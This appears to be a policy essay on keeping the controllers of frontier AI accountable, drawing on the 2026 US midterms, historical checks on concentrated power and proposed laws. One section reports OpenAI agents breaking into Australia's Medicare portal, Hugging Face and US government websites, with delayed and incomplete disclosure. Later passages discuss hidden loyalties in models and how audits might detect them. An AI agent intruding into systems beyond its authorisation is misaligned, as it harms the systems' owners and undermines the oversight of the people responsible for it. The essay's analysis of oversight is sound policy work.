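A better test is whether voters crossed party lines over AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed a data centre in their community chose Democrats. But most Republicans also opposed one, and this didn't stop them from voting mainly for Republican candidates.

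Democrats who focused their advertising on data centres also tended to do worse than other Democrats. Reason suggests that Republicans had turned against data centres too, which made it hard for Democrats to stand out. Alternatively, Democrats may have used these ads most in districts that were hard to win. Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue. In the AP-NORC survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Someone who sees no difference between the parties on AI can't use their vote to change AI policy.

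### From electricity bills to control of the frontier

Anger about electricity bills could make people curious about who owns the data centres and what runs in them. It could also distract them from who controls the most powerful AI. Researchers could test this by asking half the respondents in a survey about their bills first, then asking everyone how important it is to limit any one company's or official's control over the most powerful AI. If the half asked about bills cared more about control, that would suggest that concern about bills leads to concern about control.

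Some politicians already connect frontier AI with the question of who controls it. *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that candidates now have to take a position on the political power of big technology companies. Abdul El-Sayed, who ran in Michigan's Democratic Senate primary, proposed public ownership and public governance of AI, according to The New Republic's *A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie’s*. A campaign ad in Montana raised a concern about frontier AI that was not about who controls it. The ad featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who warned that AI might cause human extinction.

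The most common complaints could be settled without changing which few people control the best models. Reason identifies higher electricity prices as voters' main worry about data centres. If companies paid for their own power stations and compensated the neighbours, much of the opposition might disappear.

Local bans on new data centres could strengthen the few actors who control the most powerful AI. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of planned growth in US data centre capacity. This would slow the development of the most advanced AI, but companies that already had large data centres would face fewer new rivals. The political effect of the ballot measures therefore depends on whether the bans last and whether they treat existing owners the same as newcomers.

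People who voted Democratic because of their electricity bills could get closer oversight of powerful AI, even if only the politicians they elected connect the two subjects. WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask how the Department of War uses AI in military planning, what limits apply, and how its relationships with frontier developers affect its purchases. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists investigations that Democrats have promised. Hakeem Jeffries, due to become speaker of the House, wants to examine the chip company Nvidia and the Commerce Department, which controls chip exports and ordered the restrictions on Fable 5.

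Congress can also easily drop oversight that few voters asked for. Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026) predicts many subpoenas but notes that Congress struggles to enforce them. If a hearing on model testing attracts no news coverage, committee members risk little at the next election by giving up after the first refusal to comply. Culpepper would expect companies to regain their influence then.

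New legislation has better prospects than it did before November. Hashim expects Congress to pass a law in early 2027 requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models. He argues that Democrats now need few Republican votes and that lawmakers have less reason to fear the industry's money. With 55 senators, Democrats would still need President Trump's signature and five Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, thinks the best time to pass AI policy is right after the midterms, before the next primary elections make it harder. If he is right, Congress has little time to turn public concern into institutions that could last after attention fades.

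### AI agents that broke into outside systems

Several incidents in 2026 could have been focusing events. Besides the incident with the US government websites mentioned earlier, Görgen describes how an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June. In July, other OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing AI models. In September, OpenAI admitted to another intrusion, weeks after announcing new safeguards.

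The public learned about most of this late and in pieces. OpenAI discovered the Australian intrusion in August but told the government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found that OpenAI's agents had accessed the US websites, which the company hadn't noticed. The public hears about an oil spill at once and sees pictures of dead birds, but few people could see any damage from the OpenAI incidents in their own lives.

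We can't learn much from the polls about whether the incidents changed opinion. OpenAI's confirmation that its agents had accessed the US websites made the news on about 26 September, in the middle of the AP-NORC interviews. If half the interviews took place before the news and half after, chance alone could produce a difference of almost six points between them, so only a large change would stand out. A month later, hardly anyone named AI as their most important issue, so the incidents didn't make it a leading concern, though they could still have led more people to choose it as their second or third.

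The incidents may have affected executives and politicians more than voters. On 28 September, Dario Amodei gave the Senate's Republican leader suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks from AI, and the next day the industry's leaders signed a voluntary commitment at the White House. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing a common standards body since July, before most of the news came out. Hashim expects a strong law mainly because of the election results.

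Two months is also too short to judge the effect on legislation, since Congress took 17 months to act after the Exxon Valdez spill. An AI accident with visible victims would be a better test of Birkland's theory. Even then, people could react only to what someone had found and made public. When OpenAI published a list of its incidents in September, it left out the one in Australia.

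## How have democracies kept earlier concentrated powers in check?

The United States has kept holding elections even though one person can order a nuclear attack and a committee of twelve sets interest rates. It also did so in the late nineteenth century, when one company refined most of the country's oil. These cases show how democracies have restrained a few powerful people, and whether the restraints lasted once the public lost interest. The East India Company's rule in Bengal shows how long it can take to check a power when the people it harms can't vote.

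### The president and the bomb

President Harry Truman played little part in ordering the first atomic bombings. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) explains that generals wrote the order of July 1945 and the secretary of war approved it. On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, the army's chief of staff wrote that the military must not release a third bomb "without express authority from the President".

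Truman made this rule permanent over the next three years. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a civilian commission custody of the weapons. Bombs had no locks yet, so any officer who had one could set it off. The only safeguard was to keep them away from the army. In September 1948 the National Security Council formally left the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. Atomic scientists had lobbied Congress for civilian control, but the arrangement didn't need a public campaign to last.

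In November 1950 the White House stated that "by law" only the president could authorise the use of the bomb. President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* points out that no such law existed, only presidential directives. Civilian possession of the weapons didn't last. According to a book review by the Society for U.S. Intellectual History, Truman transferred a few to the military in 1951, partly to show support for it while he dismissed the popular general Douglas MacArthur. He never transferred more than nine complete weapons, but by January 1961 the military held about 90% of the country's more than 18,000. President Eisenhower had also given some commanders advance permission to use them in certain circumstances. Later presidents restricted that permission.

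The president still decides whether to launch nuclear weapons, but the reason for this rule has changed. Truman wanted to stop an overeager officer from starting a nuclear war. Knight-Boyle finds that the usual argument today is speed, since one person can order a launch faster than a group can. Civilian command restrains generals but does little to restrain the president, because nobody has a formal veto over a launch order. In a poll she cites, 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with this lack of a veto.

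### Scarry's two brakes on war

In the 1991 law review article *War and the Social Contract*, the literary scholar Elaine Scarry argues that the US Constitution restrains war in two ways. Congress has to declare war, so a president must persuade hundreds of people in an open debate. Then a large part of the population has to fight it, and those people can refuse. Desertions from the French army rose from 509 in 1914 to 21,174 in 1917. In 1919, British soldiers went on strike when they expected Winston Churchill to send them to fight in Russia.

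Nuclear weapons remove two checks on a president's power to wage war: debate in Congress and soldiers' refusal to fight. A president under missile attack might have five minutes to decide, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2010) book review, which leaves no time for Congress to debate. Launching the weapons takes only a few crews, so there is no army whose refusal could stop it. Elaine Scarry calls such weapons "out of ratio" because very few people can use them to kill very many. In Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014), she concludes that "we have to choose between nuclear weapons and democracy". She adds that secrecy makes it harder for the public to object. Of nine occasions when presidents considered using nuclear weapons, Americans knew about only the Cuban missile crisis at the time and learned of the others decades later.

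Business Standard's *Absolute power*, a review of her later book on the subject, objects that Congress gave up most of its power over war long ago. Presidents sent troops to fight without a declaration of war before 1945, as in Haiti and Nicaragua, so the bomb can't be the only cause of Congress's loss of power. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bomb Control* also finds her less convincing when she argues that the Constitution requires all citizens to share in the use of armed force.

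Scarry's argument is strongest for nuclear war. Congress has kept some power over other wars, and in 1973 it ended the bombing of Cambodia by cutting off funding. It could limit the president's power to launch nuclear weapons, though bills to do so have failed. But once a president has launched missiles, no elected majority can reverse the decision.

Elections have survived concentrated control of nuclear weapons partly because these weapons are useless for most of what governments do. A president can't use a nuclear missile to collect taxes, arrest an opponent or run a ministry without its clerks, but AI could help with all three.

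### Public concern and the 1963 test ban

Public pressure had more effect on nuclear testing than on who could order a launch. Radioactive fallout from tests in the 1950s reached wheat and milk. In September 1956 Eisenhower ordered a study of a test ban, citing people's growing concern about radiation, according to History News Network's *The Anniversary the Media--and President Bush--Ignored*. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) reports that 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem in 1959. In September 1963 the Senate approved a treaty that banned all but underground tests.

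Concern then collapsed. In 1965, only 16% named war as the most urgent problem, and the issue soon dropped off the list. The Student Peace Union's conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, but only 25 came in spring 1964, and the group disbanded. Meanwhile, the United States carried out more nuclear tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before it.

This resembles the cycle of alarm and boredom that Downs described, but Boyer gives more specific reasons. The treaty made people feel safer, and underground tests were out of sight. Nuclear strategy became so technical that few outsiders could follow it. Nuclear power stations also made nuclear technology seem friendlier, and politicians promised cheap energy and medical wonders. Useful chatbots could reduce worry about military AI in the same way, perhaps more effectively, because people use chatbots themselves.

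Activists also turned their attention to the Vietnam War, and the antinuclear movement did not recover until the late 1970s, according to Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*. The ban on atmospheric tests held throughout those years, but the arms race, which the treaty didn't limit, continued.

### Forty-one years of Standard Oil

John D. Rockefeller and his partners founded Standard Oil in Ohio in 1870, and within about ten years it refined around 90% of American oil. In 1882 its 41 investors combined their companies into a trust, which let a few trustees run them all. Congress banned monopolisation in the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890. Ohio's supreme court ruled against the trust in 1892, but its owners regrouped under a New Jersey company. The federal government sued the company in 1906, and in May 1911 the US Supreme Court ordered it to break up.

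The break-up of Standard Oil came 29 years after the trust began and 21 years after Congress passed the Sherman Act. By then, new oil fields had helped rivals grow, and Standard's share of refining had fallen to about two thirds. The break-up ended central control of the companies, but their owners kept their wealth, and Rockefeller became richer as shares in the separate companies rose.

Lamoreaux (2019) argues in *The Problem of Bigness* that Americans had always feared the political power of big companies as well as high prices. Early policymakers tried to limit this power without punishing companies that had grown through innovation, so they focused on how companies treated their competitors. By the late twentieth century, the focus had narrowed to consumer welfare. A company that gained political influence while selling everyone cheap, excellent AI could easily pass a consumer welfare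 test.

Controlling the trusts took much more public attention than controlling the bomb. Journalists such as Ida Tarbell exposed the companies' abuses, and reformers used the public's anger to pass laws. *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (Weyl, Evans and White, 2026) lists the direct election of senators, independent regulators, labour unions and a professional civil service among the results. These institutions could continue to restrain the companies after voters turned to other concerns.

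Regulatory agencies could also lose their independence later. Congress created the Federal Trade Commission in 1914 to police unfair competition, and the law long protected its members from dismissal without cause. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the president could fire the heads of such agencies at will, except at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

### Why the Federal Reserve is different

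Congress deliberately gave the Federal Reserve its power in 1913, unlike Standard Oil, which took its own. Politicians are often tempted to cut interest rates before an election, even if this raises inflation later. An independent central bank removes that temptation, but it also lets unelected officials make decisions that can cost people their jobs or homes.

The law therefore needs to limit both the president's control over the Fed and the Fed's power over the public. The Fed's seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only "for cause", as Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026) explains. One term normally ends every two years, so a president can expect to fill two seats in a four-year term, or more if other governors leave early. Congress can change the Fed's goals or abolish the Fed with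 an ordinary law. In the late 1970s, Congress told the Fed to pursue stable prices and high employment, and to report to Congress twice a year.

Congress had set a stricter limit on the Fed's early predecessors, the First and Second Banks of the United States, by giving each a charter that lasted only twenty years. Neither bank got a renewal, so both lost their public role without a law against them.

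Few voters follow monetary policy closely, but banks and investors watch every Federal Reserve decision because they can lose money on it. Customers and rivals also watch AI companies, but they may care much more about prices and performance than about who gains political power.

President Trump's conflict with the Fed shows that its protection is not secure. In August 2025 he tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, after accusing her of mortgage fraud, which she denies. If he replaced her, his appointees could have a majority on the board. *Supreme Court rules against Donald Trump* (Sherman, 2026) reports that the Justice Department also opened a criminal investigation of Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chairman, and later dropped it. On the day the Supreme Court weakened the other agencies, it voted five to four to let Cook stay while her case continued.

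That ruling preserved the Fed's independence by only one vote. *What the Supreme Court's ruling in the Cook case means for Federal Reserve independence* (Rugaber, 2026) quotes Kathryn Judge, a law professor who thinks the Fed is weaker now that no other agency has the same protection. Days later, the president said of Powell's successor, Kevin Warsh, "I know where he'd like to be", according to Fortune (2026). Even if Warsh ignores such remarks, they make it harder for investors to believe that he decides independently.

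### A company that governed Bengal

The East India Company, a British trading company with its own army, won control of Bengal at the Battle of Plassey in 1757. In 1765 it gained the right to collect the region's taxes. Its shareholders in London now profited from governing tens of millions of people. A famine that began in 1769 killed a large part of the population, perhaps millions, while the company kept collecting taxes.

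The British Parliament intervened in the East India Company mainly when the company ran short of money. The Regulating Act of 1773 accompanied a government loan, and a 1784 law created a board to supervise the company. Parliament also tried Warren Hastings, the former governor-general, for corruption and abuse of power, but acquitted him in 1795 after a seven-year trial. The company continued to govern until 1858, when the Crown took over after a huge rebellion. By then, 93 years had passed since the company gained the right to tax Bengal, and the people there still had no vote.

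Britain was not yet a democracy by Dahl's standard, since few people could vote, but that only partly explains the delay. Members of Parliament owned shares in the company, and from 1767 it paid the government £400,000 a year. Both benefited from the company they could have stopped, and the people who suffered most under it could not vote them out. Countries that depend on foreign AI could face a similar problem, though they would still have their own governments.

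### How similar is AI?

| Power | Breadth of use | Ownership | Speed of change | Human staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear weapons | Narrow, mainly deterrence and war | Public | Years for a new weapon | Many to maintain them, few to launch them |
| Standard Oil | One industry that served most homes | Private | Decades | About 60,000 in 1909 |
| Federal Reserve | Few tools, but effects across the economy | Mostly public | Slow, apart from crises | Thousands, with a small committee in charge |
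| East India Company | Trade, taxes, courts and war | Private, with a state charter | Decades | Officials and a large army, mostly Indian |
| Frontier AI | Most office work, research, surveillance and war | Mostly private | Months | Thousands to build it, but it could replace many more |

AI is closest to the East India Company in breadth and ownership. The comparison is worrying because the company's power lasted longest. But it is only one case, and Bengal's lack of representation probably mattered more than the company's structure. American voters, by contrast, can already elect people who promise to regulate AI companies.

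AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that weaken the comparison. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that AI is software, that it changes much faster, and that private industry leads its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear weapons early on. Truman, for example, did not have to take them away from a company with millions of customers. A government can also count missiles more easily than copies of a model.

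AI's rapid progress makes the history of the trusts less reassuring. The federal case against Standard Oil took four and a half years. If the length of tasks that the best AI can complete kept doubling every 5.5 months, it would grow about 900-fold in that time. The trend may slow, but a court could still rule on a company whose products and power had changed completely since the case began. Governments can act faster when they want to, as the June order against Fable 5 showed, but the executive issued that order alone.

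All the earlier powers also needed many people to cooperate. Standard Oil's workers could strike, and the East India Company's Indian soldiers began the rebellion that ended its rule. Even the Fed relies on economists who can resign or speak to the press. A few people with loyal AI might not need such staff, so they could escape a restraint that earlier holders of power could never remove.

### Learning from the survivors

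We can't estimate how often democracies survive concentrated power from the three American cases, because elections continued in all of them. Suppose ten democracies faced such a danger and four collapsed. Someone who studied only the other six would find a perfect record. Democracy failed in Germany. From 1930 its president used emergency powers to let chancellors govern without a majority in parliament, and in 1933 Hitler used the same powers to help destroy democracy.

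The three cases aren't independent, either. In each, the United States was rich, had strong courts and had held elections for generations. It may also have been lucky. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, thought the country came very close to nuclear catastrophe three times under Kennedy alone. If one of those crises had ended in war, nobody would now cite civilian command as a success.

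The cases show that elections can continue for decades alongside a very concentrated power, and that a check can outlast the public attention that produced it. Each check also gave someone else more power. Civilian command strengthened the president, antitrust law strengthened the federal government, and the Fed's independence strengthened its governors. Taking AI away from company executives would likewise give more power to whoever took charge of it. None of the American cases involved a power that could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse that person's orders.

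## Which rules and institutions could keep the controllers of AI accountable?

Most AI laws require developers to test their best models, publish safety plans and report accidents, but few limit what a company or government may do with the power those models give it.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses such a risk. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, protect the models against hackers and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order them to withdraw a model from the European market.

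California's SB 53 has a higher threshold of 10^26 operations, and its strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains that developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report safety concerns.

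New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The reasoning behind SB 53 is that governments don't yet know which rules they need. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) explains that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safeguards and officials check their claims, but a published safety plan restrains a company only if someone reads it and can act on it.

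California's fines are too small to worry a large developer. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and Anthropic took in that much every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. The maximum European fine depends on revenue, and would be almost $1 billion for Anthropic if its revenue stayed at that level all year.

These laws also don't cover much of the danger to democracy. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A company could gain control of a ministry's decisions without doing either. The European definition is broader and includes harm to fundamental rights, but the Act exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. An American state can't regulate the president's use of AI, so only older checks, such as courts and Congress, restrain a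 president with loyal AI.

The United States has no general federal law on frontier AI. In June, a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives published a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). As of early December, nobody had formally introduced it (Newsweek, 2026, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*). A Senate draft from September would make AI companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

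Three years is a long time to suspend state laws because, at the current rate of progress, the best AI would be able to complete tasks more than 90 times as long as those it can complete now before the states could act again. A single federal law would be simpler for companies and could be stronger than the state laws it replaced. But if Congress passed a weak one, the states could not make up for it.

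California is already revising its law. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards on 18 November. On 7 December legislators introduced AB 1, which would strengthen SB 53. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) hopes and expects the bill to pass in a similar form.

### The White House commitment

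On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Each company is supposed to adopt internal controls, hire an independent auditor to test them, and have a board committee review the results. Görgen adds that the companies should assign a team to prevent unintended intrusions by their models.

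Trump called the agreement "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. He planned to name someone to oversee it and suggested a committee of about ten people to watch the industry (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). But Görgen points out that this committee had no defined members, timetable or powers, and that no public authority receives the auditors' reports. House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "consequences" for companies that broke the agreement but did not specify any.

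Enforcement therefore falls mainly to the companies' own boards. A board can usually dismiss a chief executive who ignores an audit, but Mark Zuckerberg, who signed for Meta, controls a majority of its shareholder votes and can replace its directors. The Federal Trade Commission could sue a company that deceived customers about its safety controls, but the president can now fire the commission's members at will. He could also pressure a company through export controls or government contracts. If enforcement depended on him, only the companies he wanted to punish would be held to the agreement.

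The commitment could still be useful as a draft for a law. It says that "it may make sense to codify these steps", and companies that already pay for audits would have less reason to oppose a law requiring them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also plan to launch a joint standards body by early 2027, which, according to Görgen, would decide how companies report incidents.

American stockbrokers have a self-regulatory body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which can fine or expel its members. It has real power because the law requires most brokers to join and a public regulator approves its rules. An AI standards body without these features could set good rules while the public was watching, but its members could later drop them with few consequences.

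### Why compute thresholds may miss the frontier

Laws use training compute as a threshold because officials can apply it before anyone has tested the model. The threshold works less well when developers learn to train better models with less compute. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives data on how Anthropic's models have improved. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, used under 10^26 operations.

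Anthropic may still be subject to SB 53, because one model above the threshold is enough to bring its developer under the law. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov points out that Mythos and Fable, the company's largest models, may well have used more than 10^26 operations. But SB 53's requirement to publish a report on each new frontier model would not cover the models below the threshold, even if they were better than a rival's larger ones.

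Thresholds also become less effective with time. If better algorithms make the same compute *g* times as effective each year, a model that takes *C* operations to train today will fall below a threshold of *T* after

t = log(C/T) / log g

years. With *g* at 2.8, the figure that Gundlach and colleagues used, a developer could match a model that takes 10^26 operations today with only 10^25 in about 2.2 years. A company that kept its algorithms secret could fall below the threshold before anyone else, while still having the best model.

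backslashN worries most about international agreements. A treaty might require governments to monitor large data centres and assume that smaller ones can't train dangerous models. If frontier training needs less compute than the negotiators thought, a secret project could use data centres that nobody monitors. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require, and he expects a model as good as the latest Fable to need more than 10^26 operations even with recent improvements.

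Some developers have suggested limits based on loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree not to push loss below certain levels until they can monitor their models well enough. But loss measures progress only in the first stage of training, before the model practises tasks and receives rewards. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan warns that if only loss were limited, companies might rely more on later training, which could bring its own safety risks.

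Compute thresholds also don't measure how many copies of a model someone runs, which can matter as much for political power as the model's capability.

Lowering the threshold would cover more models but also more small companies. An Anthropic-drafted federal bill sets it at 10^25 operations, and the investor David Sacks objects that the bill would eventually apply to most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*). Adding a spending test could protect start-ups. SB 27, another bill introduced in California on 7 December, would apply only to developers that had spent over $1 billion on frontier research in a year and used more than 10^25 operations to train a model.

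Anthropic would rather measure what finished models can do, whether they can escape monitoring, and how much AI contributes to developing new models. These measurements are closer to the danger, but officials can't make them from outside. Officials can estimate a data centre's computing power from its chips and electricity use, but they need a company's cooperation to test a model it hasn't released.

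### Spreading capability

Several proposals aim to prevent a few actors from controlling the best AI, which would weaken premises 3 and 4 of the argument. The simplest is to publish a model's weights, since the model then stays available without a regulator's help, even if voters lose interest. But each published model becomes outdated quickly, so the public depends on developers to keep publishing new ones. A government could make publication a condition of research grants, though the grants would have to be enormous to pay for a frontier model.

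Nobody can recall a published model if it turns out to be dangerous, and users can remove its safeguards by changing its parameters. These risks were easier to accept before open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 could build working cyberattacks.

Public compute would help people who have a model but can't afford to run or train one at scale. SB 53 set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing service for California, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*. Such a service could hardly compete with the leading companies, since a public centre with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have about 0.6% of OpenAI's computing power. It would be more useful to university researchers who want to check companies' claims. It would also need money every year, so a legislature could quietly let it decline. Whoever decided which researchers could use it would also gain some power.

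Cotra proposes a more direct rule, under which an AI company that uses a model internally must let anyone buy access to it. This would stop the leading company from keeping its best model to itself. Inspectors would need to see the company's internal systems to know which models its employees and agents were using.

The rule would need further conditions to work. A company could technically comply while charging $10 million an hour, or while selling too little access for anyone else to do much with it. Even at a fair price, the rule would give rivals and governments AI of the same quality as the company's but not the same quantity, because the company would have far more compute than most of its customers.

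A literal version of Cotra's rule would also forbid some careful releases. For example, Anthropic could not have used Mythos Preview itself while offering it only to trusted defenders. An exception for dangerous models would allow such releases but create a loophole, because the models that bring the most power are often the most dangerous. An outside body, instead of the company, could decide which models qualify and make each exception expire after a few months.

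Similarly, SB 27 would bar a large developer from using a new model to automate its own AI research for a set time after finishing it, though the developer could sell and test the model during that time. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who have advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27* because they think it would slow AI development. The delay is a way to keep a company from using a new model to widen its lead before customers have it. But a company could still do so by waiting out the delay without selling the model, so Cotra's rule would still add something.

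Rules on how companies use their own AI models internally would be hard to enforce without public attention. Outsiders can notice when a company raises prices or withdraws a product, but they can't see a model it never announces. Inspectors would need legal powers and a stable budget, and employees would need protection for reporting hidden models.

### AI that obeys the law before its owner

Some rules would let a few actors keep powerful AI but limit what they could do with it, so they are relevant to premise 5. Cotra wants companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, and to adopt controls that stop a chief executive from secretly training them to do otherwise. For example, a company could require several people from different departments to approve any change to a model's training, and keep a record that no single person could delete.

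This would be most useful against a coup, because every copy of an army's AI could refuse to help arrest members of parliament or fire on peaceful protesters.

An AI bound only by the law would be much less useful against a slow erosion of democracy, because a government with a majority in parliament can change the law to make its orders lawful. Such an AI would have given the Department of War the "all lawful uses" it demanded from Anthropic, including any surveillance the law permitted.

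The law is often unclear as well. Courts took months to consider the government's treatment of Anthropic, and then disagreed. An AI in the middle of an operation can't wait for such a ruling. It would be safer for the AI to refuse clearly illegal orders and pass doubtful ones to people who could be held responsible. Armies would dislike even this, since people could die if the AI wrongly refused an order during a war.

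Outsiders would have to check that models really behave this way. Suppose an audit has a 30% chance of finding a hidden loyalty. Three independent audits would find it about 66% of the time, because

1 − (1 − 0.3)^3 = 0.657

If all three auditors used the same method, the chance might stay close to 30%. So governments would benefit from paying several teams to use different methods, even if this seemed wasteful.

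Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams (Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). They would check safety practices and report incidents. This is better access than most auditors have, but the company could withdraw it. A law could give evaluators a right of entry and forbid the company from choosing evaluators or paying them directly.

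Checking AI in armies and intelligence agencies would be harder, because most outside evaluators could not see secret systems. Courts or legislators would need their own inspectors with security clearances. A safeguard built into these systems could keep working for years after the public forgot about it, as long as inspectors checked each new model before an agency used it. If the checks stopped, the next update could remove the safeguard without anyone noticing.

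### Better AI for legislatures, courts and journalists

Institutions that check the powerful could use frontier AI too. A parliamentary committee could use it to find contradictions in a ministry's accounts, and a newspaper could use it to search leaked documents. Such uses would make it easier for elected officials to overrule a company's advice and help prevent a hollowed-out democracy.

Using AI to read every new rule would cost a legislature very little. In the earlier example, ministries issued 10,000 new rules a year and a committee could examine only 100. If each rule were 10,000 tokens long, feeding all of them to a model at the price of Mythos 5.2 would cost $800. The committee would spend far more on experts to investigate the problems it found and on lawyers to force ministries to hand over documents. Fable 5.2 is currently nearly as good as Mythos 5.2 at most research, so legislatures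 need money and legal powers more urgently than special access to the best models. That would change if companies began to keep their best models for themselves.

A judge who used Claude to analyse Anthropic's lawsuit against the government would be relying on one side's product. A committee investigating OpenAI should not depend on OpenAI's models. These institutions need several suppliers, including at least one open-weight model that nobody can switch off or change. Newspapers would also have to pay for their own access or get it from an independent fund, since a company that gave them free access could withdraw it after an unfriendly article.

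Few people know enough to supervise AI companies. Of the experts who worked on the Carnegie report about SB 53, one has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third now works for the California emergency office that receives incident reports. Such moves can spread useful knowledge, but officials who hope for a job at a company may be reluctant to anger it. Higher public salaries and a waiting period before officials join a company they supervised would help, though the waiting period might deter some good candidates.

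Expert bodies are also vulnerable to defunding when few people are paying attention. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on science and technology, but stopped funding it in 1995, and the office closed with little public protest. An annual budget vote gives a legislature an easy way to punish experts for unwelcome findings. A budget fixed for several years, perhaps funded by a fee on large AI developers, would make a similar closure harder.

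### Keeping citizens' leverage

None of these measures would restore the leverage that people lose when governments no longer need their work. One response is to give citizens a share of AI companies. Görgen reports that Anthropic was seeking a valuation above $2 trillion in its planned stock market launch. If the government bought 10% of the company for a public fund at a $2 trillion valuation, each American's share would be worth about $590. A 3% annual return would pay each person less than $18 a year. The fund would provide a meaningful income only if it owned shares in many companies or their value rose enormously.

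Alaska shows how such a scheme can survive. Since 1982 the state has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the cut became a leading issue in the next election for governor. Even people who don't follow budget debates notice when their payment shrinks. But a dividend gives citizens no leverage, because they have nothing to withhold. Shares with voting rights would give them some influence over a company if they or their representatives controlled the votes and the founders had no special class of shares that outvoted everyone else.

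Taxes on AI profits or computing power could raise more money, and governments already have agencies to collect them. But the history of oil suggests that a government with this income needs its citizens less. Some economists who study oil states have proposed that governments pay the revenue directly to citizens and then tax part of it back. If a government paid out $100 billion and took back $40 billion in income tax, people would see how much they were giving up and might demand more from the government in return. The government could still stop the payments, so the arrangement would protect citizens only while they could vote the government out. Large companies could also threaten to move their profits abroad unless several countries taxed them at similar rates.

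Workers have more bargaining power now than they would if AI could replace them. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days and won limits on studios' use of AI. Most workers don't belong to a union, though, and union contracts usually expire after a few years, when employers may need the workers less. Unions could therefore try to win longer-lasting rights, such as seats on company boards.

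In Germany, employees elect half the supervisory board in most companies with more than 2,000 workers in the country. Shareholders can choose the chair, who breaks ties. Courts enforce the employees' right even when few outsiders think about it. However, a company that replaced most of its workers with AI could fall below 2,000 and become exempt. Legislators could base the threshold on revenue instead, and let customers or the general public elect some of the board.

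### Spreading or restricting the best AI

More people with powerful AI means fewer opportunities for one group to dominate everyone else, but more chances for someone to cause a disaster. An invented example makes the trade-off clearer. Suppose *k* independent groups have a powerful model, and each has a chance *m* of using it to cause a catastrophe. Suppose also that the chance of someone seizing power is *q* with one holder, and falls in proportion to the number of holders. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the total risk is roughly

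1 − (1 − m)^k + q/k

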